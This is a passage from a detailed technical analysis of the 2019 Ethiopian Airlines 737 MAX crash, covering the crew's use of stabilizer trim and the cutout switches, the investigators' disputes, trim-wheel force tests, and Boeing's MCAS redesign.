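The 80-pound figure at cutout comes from BEA, which also gives a higher range of 100 to 125 pounds for the captain's pull around the first MCAS command. The preliminary report puts the stabilizer at 2.4 units after the first correction, not 2.3. These differences don't change the sequence of events.

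### Thirty-eight seconds to the cutout

The first MCAS command moved the stabilizer by the full 2.5 units. The captain held the nose up with the column and pressed the thumb switches for two seconds, which reversed about a tenth of that movement. Five seconds after he released them, MCAS started again.

When MCAS activated a second time, the ground-proximity warning sounded "don't sink", and the captain repeatedly asked the first officer to trim with him. Both pilots' thumb switches run the same motor, so using both would not have moved the stabilizer any faster. Nine seconds of nose-up trim reversed the second MCAS command almost exactly but left nearly all of the first in place.

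The first officer then suggested "stab trim cut-out" twice, and the captain agreed. The first officer had 361 flight hours, and he connected the problem to the stabilizer about 35 seconds after it began, with the stick shaker running and the ground-proximity warning sounding. The captain of Lion Air 043 took more than two minutes after his urgency call to make the same connection, though he had no bulletin to prepare him.

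It is hard to tell why the nose-up trim stopped when it did. The flight recorder registers a thumb-switch command only when both cutout switches are at NORMAL, so releasing the thumb switches and throwing the cutout switches look the same in the data. According to the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau, the captain stopped trimming at 05:40:37, after the ground-proximity alerts ended, and the cutout followed about a second later. BEA places the cutout during the nine seconds of trimming. If BEA is right, the first officer may have interrupted a correction that the captain was still making.

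### What the cutout stopped and what it took away

At 05:40:43, MCAS commanded nose-down trim, but the stabilizer did not move. Investigators inferred from this that the crew had set the trim cutout switches to cutout, because the flight recorder does not record their position.

The cutout switches blocked an MCAS command when the aircraft was only 1,500 feet above the airport. If that command had moved the stabilizer 1.3 units, as the last MCAS command of the flight did, the stabilizer would have reached 1.0 unit. Instead, the crew flew on for two and a half minutes and climbed another 4,700 feet.

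The stabilizer was 2.3 units below where the autopilot had left it, and the trim motor that could have brought it back no longer had power. The pilots had to pull back on the control column with an average force of 94 pounds over this period, well over the certification limit for even a short pull.

The nose moved between 7 degrees up and 2 degrees down. It rose when both pilots pulled and fell when only one did. Both pilots therefore had to pull on the columns to keep the aircraft climbing, which left neither free to turn the trim wheel. They were also talking to air traffic control and trying to reach 14,000 feet, the minimum safe altitude in that area.

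The engines were still near takeoff thrust. The overspeed warning began at about 05:41:20, when the aircraft passed its 340-knot limit, and continued until the flight ended. The true airspeed reading settled between 360 and 375 knots, while the captain's display showed 335 to 350.

### Five seconds at the trim wheel

At 05:41:46, the captain asked whether the trim was working. The first officer said it wasn't and offered to try it manually. Three seconds after the captain's question, the cockpit microphone picked up a click like the trim wheel's handle unfolding. The first officer said "trim up", and about five seconds after the click he reported that it was not working. The captain then asked the first officer to keep pulling with him.

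When the preliminary report came out, AVweb's *Report At Odds With Claim That Ethiopian Pilots Followed Boeing Guidance* pointed out that "manually" could have meant either the wheel or the thumb switches. The click in the later transcript makes the wheel much more likely.

The data rule out useful progress with the manual trim wheel, but they do not prove that the wheel was immovable. No instrument measured how hard the first officer pushed or whether the wheel moved slightly. Moving the stabilizer one unit takes about 15 turns, so one turn moves it less than a tenth of a unit, too little to show clearly in the published positions.

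Five seconds was also far too short to retrim by hand. Returning the stabilizer from 2.3 units to 4.6 would have taken about 35 turns of the wheel, or 35 seconds at one turn a second, even if the wheel turned freely. It was probably very hard to turn, because the aircraft was flying fast and the captain was pulling the column while the first officer tried to trim. According to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, the Ethiopian investigators concluded that manual trim would have needed too much force and too much time. Investigators later tested the force outside the aircraft.

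A footnote in the final report gives the stabilizer position during the attempt as −2.7 units, but this figure can be disregarded because it is beyond the nose-down end of the scale and inconsistent with every other reading.

The preliminary report shows that the stabilizer drifted from 2.3 units to 2.1 between the cutout and 05:43:11, equal to about three turns of the trim wheel in the wrong direction. Neither Ethiopian report explains this. The first officer could have turned the wheel the wrong way, but he had just said "trim up", and a gradual drift does not match five seconds of cranking. The air load from the raised elevator also pushed the stabilizer in that direction, although its brakes should have stopped it from slipping. The drift added less than a tenth to the existing mistrim.

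### Electric trim comes back on

At 05:43:04, the captain asked whether they should pull together and said that the pitch was "not enough". Four seconds later he said "put them up", and the microphone recorded a click like that of the cutout switches moving back to NORMAL. Two brief nose-up trim inputs then appeared in the flight data, which confirms that the crew had restored electric trim.

Neither pilot gave a reason on the published transcript for turning the electric trim back on. They may have wanted the thumb switches back after the wheel failed. They also wanted the autopilot, which the captain asked for two seconds after the words "put them up". This made some sense, because MCAS does not operate with the autopilot on. But the autopilot engages only if the force on the column is below 5 pounds, and the crew was pulling with nearly 100. It did not engage, and the captain told the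 first officer to leave it.

Boeing and the FAA had told pilots to set both stabilizer trim switches to cutout and leave them there for the rest of the flight. The crew followed the central instruction by setting both switches to cutout, but this left them unable to trim the aircraft, and they then moved the switches out of cutout. AVweb therefore disputed Ethiopian Airlines' statement that its pilots had followed the emergency procedures.

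The two trim inputs moved the stabilizer from 2.1 units to 2.3. The movement was small, but it shows that the motor could still trim nose-up at 367 knots while the pilots were pulling on the columns. The crew could now correct the mistrim electrically, but they used the trim only briefly. MCAS began its next command about five seconds after the last input.

That command moved the stabilizer 1.3 units, about half as far as the first. But the aircraft was now flying at 367 knots instead of 267, so by the square law 1.3 units had about the same effect as 2.5 units at the lower speed.

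As the command was ending, the crew's combined pull fell from 100 pounds to 78 in three and a half seconds. The aircraft pitched from half a degree nose-up to nearly 8 degrees nose-down and was soon descending at more than 5,000 feet per minute. The pilots pulled harder again, but the nose kept falling. The final report gives their peak force as 180 pounds in its history of the flight and 110 pounds in its summary. Neither Ethiopian report lists another electric trim input. When the recording ended, the aircraft was more than 40 degrees nose-down at 500 knots.

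### The investigators disagree

Ethiopia published its final report on 23 December 2022. It gave one probable cause, repeated nose-down commands from MCAS in response to false sensor data. SKYbrary lists ten contributing factors, none of which concerns the crew's actions. They include MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, Boeing's untested assumptions about multiple alerts, the missing AOA DISAGREE alert, the lack of MCAS training and Boeing's failure to answer the airline's questions. The head of the investigation, Amdeye Ayalew, accused Boeing of failing to disclose the problems with MCAS "early and attentively", according to Africanews' *Ethiopia state investigators releases final report on deadly 2019 Boeing 737* (2022).

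The American and French agencies that took part in the investigation accepted that MCAS started the accident but thought the report neglected the crew's actions and training. The NTSB (2022) published its comments separately after Ethiopia left them out of the final report. A month later, the NTSB (2023) added objections to several findings.

All three countries had some stake in the outcome. Ethiopia's government owns the airline, and the Ethiopian investigators answer to the transport ministry. The NTSB represented the United States, where the aircraft was built. The BEA had less at stake, though a French company makes half of each engine. The flight data is therefore a better basis for judging their arguments than who made them.

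BEA also criticizes the crew's actions before MCAS activated. When the stick shaker began, the crew should have performed the stall recovery procedure from memory by holding the column firmly, disengaging the autopilot and autothrottle, and lowering the nose. They only lowered the nose. When an alert then showed that the two airspeeds disagreed, they should have followed the Airspeed Unreliable checklist. With the flaps extended, this requires a pitch of 10 degrees nose up and 80 percent thrust, with the autopilot and autothrottle off. Instead, the captain kept trying to engage the autopilot, at first below the airline's 500-foot minimum for engaging it.

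The Ethiopian investigators' answer about the autopilot is reasonable. SKYbrary reports that they cited training guidance recommending automation to reduce workload in an emergency, and Boeing's November 2018 bulletin, which described the uncommanded trim as a problem of manual flight. A pilot who had read the bulletin might well see the autopilot as protection against uncommanded trim.

The crew may also never have seen the airspeed alert. The flight recorder did not register it. BEA infers from calculations and a simulator that the alert appeared, and from the pilots' silence that they missed it. If they did miss it, it is harder to blame them for not opening its checklist. They can't have missed the stick shaker, though, so BEA has a stronger case about the stall procedure. Working through either procedure before raising the flaps would have kept MCAS off for longer.

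According to the BEA, the high thrust made the controls harder to manage for the rest of the flight, and the captain's failure to reduce it contributed to the accident. The flight data support the claim about control difficulty well, since the aircraft gained about 65 knots between the first MCAS command and the cutout, and kept accelerating.

The Ethiopian account helps explain why the crew left the throttles alone. The autothrottle failed to reduce thrust and gave no alert. The red and black band marking speeds that are too low or too high covered the captain's whole airspeed scale. The stick shaker was also warning of a stall, so he had reason to hesitate before reducing power. But the first officer's display was correct, and both pilots said "speed" after the overspeed warning started. From that warning, they had almost two minutes to pull the throttles back before they restored electric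 trim. BEA suggests that the effort of holding the columns had reduced their ability to think through the problem, which is probably a better explanation than ignorance of what the throttles do.

The NTSB named "inadequate use of manual electric trim" and poor thrust management as causes of the accident alongside MCAS. The BEA listed insufficient electric trim as a contributing factor. It reports that crews in the simulator found it instinctive to trim for as long as they needed to lighten the column, but recognized that trimming so much was unusual in normal flight.

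The best-supported criticism of the crew's handling is that their trim inputs were too short to relieve the heavy force on the control column. But the simulator crews had reason to expect the problem because they were taking part in an investigation. In the Ethiopian report's defense, Boeing had also designed MCAS on the assumption that pilots would trim long enough to relieve that force, and two crews in five months had not.

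BEA also criticized the airline for distributing information about MCAS only through Logipad, an electronic system that did not check whether pilots had read or understood it. The NTSB likewise blamed the airline for not preparing its crews. The first officer's suggestion to use the cutout switches shows that he knew the main instruction. The crew did not trim out the column force first, an optional step that a test of their understanding might have brought to their attention.

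The BEA thought the first officer was overwhelmed from the moment the stick shaker started, and that the two pilots hardly discussed what was wrong. It complained that Ethiopia had removed parts of the cockpit transcript showing his difficulties, as FlightGlobal also reported. The published transcript has several timestamps with no text, so it is unclear what, if anything, the pilots said at those points. The first officer did suggest using the cutout switches, which does not fit well with his being overwhelmed throughout.

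AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* quotes John Lauber, a former NTSB member who later held senior safety posts at Delta and Airbus, as saying that the investigation should have explored "why the flight crew failed to take meaningful action". He is right that it should have examined the crew's actions more closely, but using the cutout switches was surely a meaningful action.

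The NTSB made the strongest claim, writing that good crew management, using the procedures of the time, "would have allowed the crew to recover the airplane" (quoted in Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*). Whether this is true depends on what else the crew could have done, and when.

### Trimming fully before the cutout

At 05:40:37, the stabilizer was at 2.3 units and electric trim was moving it nose-up at about 0.2 units per second. Holding the thumb switches for another 11 or 12 seconds would have returned it to 4.6, where the autopilot had left it. Slightly less time would probably have been enough, because a faster aircraft needs less nose-up trim. MCAS could not have interfered while a pilot was pressing the switches. The crew could then have used the cutout switches with the aircraft nearly in trim, much as on Lion Air 043.

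Of the possible changes to the crew's actions, using more electric trim had the best chance of saving the flight. Most of the case for it rests on data. The motor was working, the trim rate is known, and the captain of Lion Air 610 had repeatedly reversed MCAS with electric trim. The Ethiopian aircraft was low but climbing slightly, and each second of trim would have reduced the force needed to hold the column.

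The view that the captain should have kept pressing the trim switches relies on hindsight. He had already held them for nine seconds, the alarm had stopped, and his first officer was proposing the correct emergency action. Under the bulletin, pilots could trim before the cutout but did not have to. The NTSB's claim that existing procedures were enough is only partly convincing, because the procedures allowed the crew to trim first but also allowed them to use the cutout switches with the stabilizer at 2.3 units.

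The crew had a second opportunity to retrim at 05:43:11, with electric trim restored and the aircraft about 6,200 feet above the airport. A pilot could have held the thumb switches for about 12 seconds to bring the stabilizer from 2.1 units back to 4.6. The brief inputs show that the motor could move it, at least over a short distance. The crew would then have needed to throw the cutout switches again within five seconds of releasing the thumb switches. This plan was sound in principle, and the bulletin mentioned the five seconds, but by then the pilots had been pulling on the control column for more than three minutes and believed that the trim did not work.

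### Reducing thrust earlier

For the same stabilizer and elevator positions, the air loads at 267 knots would have been about 65 percent of those at 332 knots, the speed at the cutout, and 53 percent of those at 367 knots. The column would also have taken less force to move. BEA's view that the speed made both the column and the wheel harder to move is therefore well founded.

The flight data do not show whether the crew could have turned the trim wheel. They contain no wheel forces, so nobody can use them to calculate the speed at which the first officer would have succeeded. Slowing down also has drawbacks, because reducing thrust lets the nose drop and takes the aircraft further from its in-trim speed.

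The best time to reduce thrust was before the crew retracted the flaps, when the stabilizer was near balance and the column forces were light. Setting the 80 percent thrust in the Airspeed Unreliable checklist would have slowed the acceleration before MCAS could activate. This would have given the crew a better chance of dealing with the false commands, though it would not have prevented them. Reducing thrust at the cutout, 1,500 feet above the airport with the captain already pulling 80 pounds, would have been much riskier. After the overspeed warning, the aircraft had more height and speed to spare, so a gradual reduction would probably have helped, but how much is a guess.

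### Unloading the stabilizer at that height

The remaining possibility was the unloading technique, in which the pilots relax the column to make the wheel easier to turn. Boeing's 1975 instructor guide set limits for practising it, and the flight data show how far outside them the aircraft was:

| | Boeing's limits for practice | At the cutout | When electric trim came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | At least 5,000 feet above terrain | 1,500 feet above the airport | 6,200 feet above the airport |
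| Airspeed | 210 to 280 knots | 332 knots | 367 knots |
| Mistrim | No more than 2 units | About 2.3 units | About 2.5 units |

These were training limits, so exceeding them did not make recovery impossible, but the aircraft's height at the cutout is enough to make the technique look unworkable. In the thinner air at Addis Ababa, an indicated 332 knots is a true airspeed of roughly 385 knots. At that speed, ten seconds of descent at 10 degrees would have used about 1,100 of the 1,500 feet before the pilots began to pull out. The first officer would have needed about 35 turns of the wheel, so one short descent would probably not have been enough.

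When the first officer tried the trim wheel, the aircraft was about 3,000 feet above the airport, still below Boeing's practice height. At 05:43 it was higher. The two pilots had earlier raised the nose to 7 degrees by pulling together, so they might have been able to begin Boeing's cycle by raising the nose. They would then have had to release some of that pull so that the first officer could crank the wheel, and repeat this several times.

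The last seconds of the flight roughly show what could happen when the pilots relaxed their pull. As it fell by 22 pounds, the nose dropped more than 8 degrees. MCAS was also moving the stabilizer at the time, so the nose should have dropped more gently if they had eased their pull after a cutout, but these figures alone are not enough to separate the two effects.

This is the counterfactual that depends most on hindsight. The captain had qualified on the 737-800 in 2011 and the first officer in 2018, long after Boeing had removed the step-by-step instructions from its manuals. To use the technique, they would have had to work out for themselves that easing the column forward would let them turn the trim wheel, with the ground close and the nose already dropping.

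## Testing whether pilots could respond in time and turn the wheel, 2019 and 2020

The Ethiopian first officer spent about five seconds at the trim wheel, and no instrument recorded how hard it was to turn. In 2019 and 2020, investigators and regulators tested whether pilots could turn the wheel and whether they would react quickly enough to a runaway stabilizer. On a test rig, participants could not turn the wheel with one hand, even though the mistrim was smaller than on the Ethiopian flight. In a simulator, the FAA found a computer fault that pilots might not stop in time, so it required protection that did not depend on how quickly they reacted. The FAA and EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, eventually accepted the wheel forces for the redesigned aircraft. The FAA described this work without giving the force limit or the number of people it measured.

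### A computer fault that disabled the column cutout

Boeing's first software changes after the accidents dealt with false sensor readings and repeated MCAS commands, but they depended on the flight control computer working correctly. Lemme explains at Satcom Guru that high-energy particles in the atmosphere can strike a computer chip and alter a stored value. The computer may then send a false command even though its software is correct.

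Lemme relays reports that the FAA simulated such a fault by changing two values at once. One indicated that MCAS was active, which bypassed the aft column cutout and selected the faster motor speed. The other commanded nose-down trim. Pulling the column back would therefore not stop the stabilizer. A false MCAS command ended after 2.5 degrees at most, but a command from a failed chip could continue. At MCAS's rate of 0.27 degrees per second, the stabilizer would move 2.7 degrees in ten seconds and about 4 degrees in fifteen.

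The test took place in Boeing's engineering simulator during certification work by the FAA office that oversees Boeing. That office judged the nose-down movement unacceptable, according to the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), a report by experts who had not worked on the original certification. Boeing then reclassified the failure as catastrophic, two classes above "major", its earlier rating for a false MCAS command in normal flight.

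The FAA says this failure "required timely pilot intervention" for the flight to continue safely. It does not give the number of pilots, their reaction times, or the speed and trim at the start. Lemme writes that the loss of the column cutout worsened the pilots' response. This is plausible because on an NG, pulling hard on the column would have stopped the same false command. The test showed that a slow response could lead to disaster, but too few details were published to estimate how many pilots would respond slowly.

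Lemme called the choice of these two values "very extreme", and the FAA also considered the failure extremely remote, but the airplane still had to be able to survive it. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), the rule that set the conditions for the MAX to fly again, an airliner must be able to continue safely after any single failure, and after any combination of failures that the manufacturer has not shown to be extremely improbable. The advisory board treated the computer faults as single failures, and only a prompt response from the pilots could prevent a crash after such a fault.

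The FAA therefore required that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system not depend on how quickly the crew performed an emergency procedure. When it first certified the MAX, the FAA had presumed in its guidance that pilots would deal with a runaway within about four seconds. Boeing met the new requirement by having the two flight control computers check each other's trim commands.

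### Pilots' responses in the simulator

Pilots on the FAA's advisory board also flew the original fault in an engineering simulator, with MCAS trimming nose-down again after each correction. They needed "considerable attention" and repeated use of electric trim to control the aircraft's pitch. Because they had come to evaluate this fault, they had a large advantage over a crew surprised by it. The simulator also had no motion or cockpit background noise.

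After two accidents, the board considered Boeing's original estimate of how often crews would mishandle a trim failure to be optimistic, though it thought the estimate might have seemed reasonable to someone watching simulator sessions. This is a good reason to treat the later simulator results cautiously too, including those that favour the redesigned aircraft.

For the redesign, Boeing and the FAA tested four airline crews, three from the United States and one from abroad. Each crew had a captain and a first officer from an airline that flew the MAX, and the pilots' experience varied. Nobody told them what actions to take. Specialists from EASA and Canada's regulator observed.

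The testers had seven scenarios:

- a small error in one angle-of-attack sensor, below the 5.5-degree difference at which the new software shuts MCAS down
- a 40-degree error in one sensor
- a sensor vane that breaks off just after the pilot raises the nose for takeoff
- a false Mach number during a go-around
- a false pitch reading
- a false trim command from a flight control computer with the autopilot on
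- the same computer fault in manual flight

The broken vane closely matches the start of the Ethiopian flight, but with the new software it would not have led to repeated MCAS commands, so the crews faced the alerts without the runaway trim. This was a fair test of the redesigned aircraft, but it could not show how the same crews would have handled the old one.

The sample was also small, with only four crews. Each flew at least four scenarios, so there may have been only 16 runs, or two or three per scenario. If one crew in ten responded far too slowly, a sample of four would probably include no such crew. The small sample mattered less because the FAA required that safety not depend on reaction time, so a slow crew should no longer lose the aircraft.

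EASA had its own pilots fly several failures in the engineering simulator. According to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), some results differed from those Boeing had recorded as expected, but EASA found no unsafe condition in these repeat tests. It also found that Boeing's analysis of multiple failures largely neglected human factors, meaning how people perceive and handle a problem. EASA's simulator sessions confirmed that the old Airspeed Unreliable procedure, which the Lion Air crew had been trying to complete, gave pilots an excessive workload.

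### The trim wheel on a test rig

From 16 to 19 December 2019, Ethiopian investigators worked in Seattle with representatives of the NTSB, BEA, the FAA and Boeing. They used an engineering simulator to study the alerts and the crew's workload on flight 302. The simulator's trim wheel was not calibrated for the MAX, so they tested the wheel on a separate flight controls test rig.

The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Interim Investigation Report* (2020) describes four tests. Boeing also calculated the force for the first officer's attempt, which appears in the last row:

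| Condition | Airspeed | Mistrim | Force at the wheel | Participants' experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the ground | 0 knots | None | 9.3 pounds | Easy to turn |
| At 12,000 feet | 250 knots | None | 15 pounds | Harder, but possible with one hand |
| At 12,000 feet | 340 knots | None | 21 pounds | Jerky and a strain; 15 turns would be tiring |
| At 15,000 feet | 340 knots | 1.5 units | 30 to 40 pounds | Impossible with one hand, awkward with two |
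| Flight 302, calculated | About 340 knots | About 2.5 units | 42 to 53 pounds | Not tested |

The rig could not simulate more than 1.5 units of mistrim, so no participant felt the load that the first officer faced. The investigators did not report how many people tried to turn the wheel or how strong they were. Some participants were surprised by how hard it was to turn.

The forces without mistrim fit the square law well once friction is included. On the ground there is no air load, so the 9.3 pounds is all friction. At 250 knots, the air adds 5.7 pounds. At 340 knots, the square law multiplies that air load by 1.85, to 10.5 pounds. Adding friction brings the total to about 20 pounds, close to the 21 that the rig recorded. Ignoring friction would have given a prediction of almost 28.

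Mistrim also increases the force needed to turn the wheel. The expected force in the fourth test was 35 pounds, 14 more than at the same speed in trim. If the force keeps rising at that rate, 2.5 units of mistrim would require about 44 pounds, which is within the range Boeing calculated for the accident. The figures are consistent, but they don't independently confirm each other, since the rig and the calculation probably relied on the same Boeing data.

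The Ethiopian investigators thought the fourth test confirmed that the first officer meant "hard to move" when he said the trim was not working. The test supports this reading but does not prove it. Participants could turn the wheel with both hands, and the first officer may have had both hands free, since the force data suggest he had stopped pulling his column just before he tried. But his mistrim was larger than in the test, and correcting it fully would have taken about 35 turns.

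The forces in the table also do not include the effort of turning the wheel repeatedly. Participants thought 15 turns at 21 pounds would be tiring, and the first officer needed more than twice as many turns at roughly twice the force, at least at first. At 340 knots, even with the aircraft in trim, the strain affected participants' speech. This matters in an emergency, when the pilot turning the wheel may also have to read a checklist or talk to air traffic control.

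### Training simulators and re-creations of the flight

Participants compared the rig with a training simulator made by CAE, a Canadian manufacturer. The two wheels felt similar on the ground and at 250 knots, but at 340 knots the rig's wheel was noticeably harder to turn. If the rig was accurate, the training simulator's wheel was too light at high speed, where pilots most needed to know how heavy it could become.

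This comparison was made by feel, and the Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau gives no measured forces for the CAE simulator. It also reports no comparison with the stabilizer out of trim. It is therefore unknown how large the defect was or whether other training simulators had it.

A pilot who practised in such a simulator could learn the right procedure and still be badly prepared. The wheel would behave realistically at 250 knots, but at 340 the pilot might turn it without much trouble and conclude that it was a dependable backup after using the cutout switches. The pilot would then have little reason to slow down, trim electrically first or ask the other pilot for help. Realistic forces became more important because Boeing planned to add training on the manual trim wheel, as Broderick reported in *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis*.

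The same problem affects attempts to re-create the Ethiopian flight. In Mentour Pilot's demonstration, the first officer could barely turn the wheel of an NG simulator. The real wheel would have been even harder to turn if the simulator's wheel was also too light at high speed, and easier if it was too heavy.

If a simulator's trim wheel is easier to turn than the aircraft's, a successful recovery proves very little about the aircraft, while a failure is more informative because the crew failed despite that advantage. The official sessions in the engineering simulator could show which alerts the crew faced and how busy they were, but not whether they could have turned the wheel.

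### Comparing the wheel with pilots' strength

The FAA's advisory board pointed out that no FAA rule or guidance set a maximum force for turning the trim wheel. The certification rule on controllability, 14 CFR 25.143, requires only that flying the aircraft not take exceptional skill, alertness or strength. The limits for the control column, such as 75 pounds for a short pull with both hands, do not establish how much force is acceptable on the wheel, because cranking a wheel through many turns uses the body differently.

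The FAA therefore accepted an analysis under CRI B-17, an EASA certification review item, "because existing guidance does not cover stabilizer-trim-wheel forces". The work had several steps:

1. Boeing used its engineering model to predict the force needed at different speeds and amounts of mistrim.
2. Boeing checked the predictions in flight tests that the FAA oversaw, and the FAA flew tests of its own.
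3. Testers used a mockup of the trim wheels to measure how much force people could apply. The subjects were men and women chosen to represent a range of body sizes.
4. Boeing compared the required forces with what people could supply, for situations in which pilots might have to trim by hand.

This method was sensible because it measured both the wheel and the people, rather than relying on a general assumption that pilots could turn the wheel. The FAA says the flights reached the aircraft's maximum operating speed and included mistrims well beyond any that a failure of the new MCAS could cause. The agency concluded that manual trim was "adequate" in all phases of flight, even after the most critical failures in the safety analysis.

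The published results are much less detailed than the method. The FAA's descriptions of this work do not give a maximum acceptable force, the number of people measured or the forces they achieved. They also omit how many turns people made, how long they had to keep going, whether a second pilot could help, and what CRI B-17 required. An outside reader therefore cannot check how much strength the FAA considered exceptional or how many pilots would fall short of it.

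Boeing gave the advisory board data showing that turning the wheel could take more than 50 pounds of force even within the aircraft's normal and operational envelopes, the ranges of conditions in which it is meant to fly. That is near the top of the range of forces Boeing had calculated for the Ethiopian first officer.

The board could not judge these forces in the engineering simulator because the simulator's wheel was not representative of the aircraft. It recommended that the FAA evaluate the wheel in a MAX training simulator to see whether turning it required exceptional strength. The board later closed this item after reviewing a Boeing report, *737-8/-9 Stabilizer Trim Wheel Forces*, dated 19 June 2020. The board lists the report but does not reproduce the measurements.

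The FAA's final summary states that Boeing used the completed analysis and tests to show compliance, but elsewhere it says that an analysis of how much force pilots can apply to the wheel "will be completed". The second statement is probably left over from an earlier draft, but readers cannot confirm that without the underlying report.

EASA's test flights are harder still to assess because the agency released no details of them. It flew them in Vancouver because of pandemic travel restrictions and announced on 11 September 2020 that they were complete. Aviation Week's *EASA Completes MAX Flight Testing, Joint Evaluations Up Next* identifies the aircraft as Boeing's 737-7 development aircraft. Both accident aircraft were 737-8s, a longer version.

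### The dispute over the wheel forces

EASA had publicly identified the wheel as a problem a year earlier. A pilot in the forum thread *MAX’s Return Delayed by FAA Reevaluation of 737 Safety Procedures* quoted slides that EASA's director, Patrick Ky, had presented on 3 September 2019, which listed "too high forces needed to move the manual trim wheel" after a stabilizer runaway. The pilot saw no easy fix and thought the best available solution was software that made a runaway extremely unlikely.

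In January 2021, EASA found the maximum force needed to turn the manual trim wheel acceptable because, with the new software, procedures and training, pilots should face a smaller mistrim and know better how to deal with it. None of the changes EASA required altered the wheel or its gearing. One simulator test was still outstanding. EASA had relied partly on other regulators' tests of a failure in how MCAS returns the stabilizer to its trimmed position, because the pandemic limited its pilots' access to the simulator.

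The Allied Pilots Association, the Air Line Pilots Association and the British Airline Pilots Association raised concerns about the manual trim forces in their comments on the FAA's proposal, as did Ethiopian Airlines and the United Arab Emirates' aviation regulator. Some commenters questioned the trim wheel's mechanical advantage and asked whether anyone had evaluated it in flight. One pointed out that moving the stabilizer one degree takes 15 turns of the wheel, and suggested testing pilots' strength every year.

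The FAA answered that its analysis, strength measurements and flight tests had settled the matter, and that the wheel required neither exceptional strength nor "any special or unique handling techniques". This answered the question about flight testing but did not address the number of turns, which was the more practical part of the objection. A pilot may be able to start the wheel moving and still tire before the aircraft is back in trim.

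The FAA also said that pilots would receive training in using manual trim effectively. The "special" techniques it referred to were probably methods such as the roller coaster, which Boeing had dropped from its manuals. If so, the FAA was saying that crews of the redesigned aircraft should not need that technique.

The families of those killed on the Ethiopian flight raised fundamental concerns about the design of MCAS and its availability after a failure, and asked whether its two angle-of-attack sensors were truly redundant. The FAA does not name them among the commenters who raised the forces needed to turn the trim wheel, but their objections bear on its answer to those commenters, because that answer relied on the new software preventing a large mistrim.

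The FAA has a fairly strong case on that narrower claim. A pilot who never faces a large mistrim is less likely to need great strength to turn the trim wheel, and the FAA also required that the column alone be enough to control pitch after any foreseeable failure of the Speed Trim System, which includes MCAS. Its finding applies to the redesigned aircraft, so it does not show that the Ethiopian crew could have turned the wheel.

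The FAA attributed the high forces on flight 302 to a large mistrim combined with excessive speed, but it does not say whether its test flights included a mistrim that large.

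## The redesign and the overrides that remained, 2020 to 2026

The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020 with new flight control software, revised checklists and simulator training for pilots. Boeing had made false nose-down commands much less likely and limited how far they could move the stabilizer, but it had changed the pilots' controls very little. Pulling the column still did not stop an MCAS command, either cutout switch still disabled the thumb switches, and the trim wheel was the same.

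### Comparing the two sensors

MCAS now uses the angle-of-attack sensors on both sides of the nose. Once the flaps are up, the software compares the two readings. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, it switches off the whole Speed Trim System, including MCAS, for the rest of the flight, and a SPEED TRIM FAIL light comes on. According to the FAA, Boeing chose 5.5 degrees to allow for the sensors' tolerances and for brief differences in airflow between the two sides of the nose. In both accidents the faulty sensor was off by far more than this, reading about 21 degrees too high on Lion Air 610 and almost 60 on the Ethiopian flight.

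A second check works even before the set time has passed. The computer uses the middle value of the left reading, the right reading and its own previous result. On the Ethiopian flight, the left reading jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right one was about 15. If the previous result was also about 15, the middle value would stay at about 15 and the false reading would have no effect.

Boeing added this step to deal with a sensor that oscillates. It also makes the computer follow the lower of the two readings when the angle of attack rises. A sensor that reads a few degrees high therefore can't set off MCAS early, although one that reads a few degrees low could delay it. The FAA tested the aircraft with sensor readings that differed by up to 5.5 degrees and found it safe.

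MCAS can still rely on one sensor after a failure. If a sensor's electrical circuit fails, the aircraft detects the fault and discards that sensor's reading, but MCAS keeps working with the other sensor. A bird strike on the remaining sensor could then falsely trigger MCAS. The FAA considers both failures on the same flight extremely improbable. It also says that MCAS would activate only once, and that pilots could control the aircraft with the column, the thumb switches or both.

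Many commenters on the FAA's proposal wanted at least three angle-of-attack values. With two, the software can detect that the sensors disagree but not which one is wrong, while a third would let it reject the value that doesn't match the others. The FAA replied that the MAX can fly safely without MCAS, so switching it off is enough. This is a good answer for MCAS, but the same sensors also affect the stick shaker and the airspeed and altitude displays, which the FAA left unchanged. A crew who lost a sensor vane on takeoff would no longer face repeated nose-down trim, but would still have an active stick shaker and two airspeed displays that disagreed.

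### One command, and a limit on the total

Releasing the thumb switches no longer resets MCAS. It now activates once when the angle of attack rises past the threshold, and it can activate again only after the angle falls well below the threshold and rises past it once more. The rise must happen while the flaps are up and a pilot is flying by hand. On both accident flights, the false reading was already high when the flaps came up, so this requirement alone would probably have kept MCAS from activating.

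The thumb switches still interrupt MCAS. After the pilot releases them, MCAS may continue if the angle of attack is high and still increasing, but only with what is left of the original command. For example, if MCAS commands 2 degrees of nose-down trim and has moved the stabilizer 1.2 degrees when the pilot trims nose-up by half a degree, it can then add at most 0.8 degrees. When the angle of attack falls again, MCAS removes only what it added after the pilot's input, so the stabilizer returns to where the pilot left it.

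MCAS kept its original speed and its maximum of 2.5 degrees per command, so a full command still takes about nine seconds.

Boeing also limited the total effect of repeated MCAS commands. The computer stores the stabilizer's position when MCAS first activates and compares it with the current position. If the difference reaches a limit, the computer switches off MCAS and Speed Trim for the rest of the flight. The FAA says this leaves enough elevator for the pilots to hold level flight and manoeuvre with the column alone, but does not give the limit in degrees. The stored position resets after one minute on autopilot, or after five minutes of manual flight below the MCAS threshold.

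The FAA does not expect MCAS to reach this limit, because the other changes should stop it first. The limit is still an important addition, because in the original design nothing prevented the stabilizer from overpowering the elevator if a crew failed to trim back.

### Two computers checking each other

The sensor comparison does not help if a flight control computer itself sends a false command, as in the FAA's 2019 simulator test. Boeing therefore had the two computers check each other. One computer controls the trim, and the standby computer now repeats the trim calculation using the same data.

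If the standby computer's own result disagrees with the other computer's commands for a total of one second, the standby computer takes over the Speed Trim System. It also signals a separate processor inside the faulty computer to block that computer's trim commands. At MCAS's rate, a continuous false command would move the stabilizer only about 0.27 degrees in that second. The monitor does not run when both autopilots are flying the aircraft together, as in an automatic landing.

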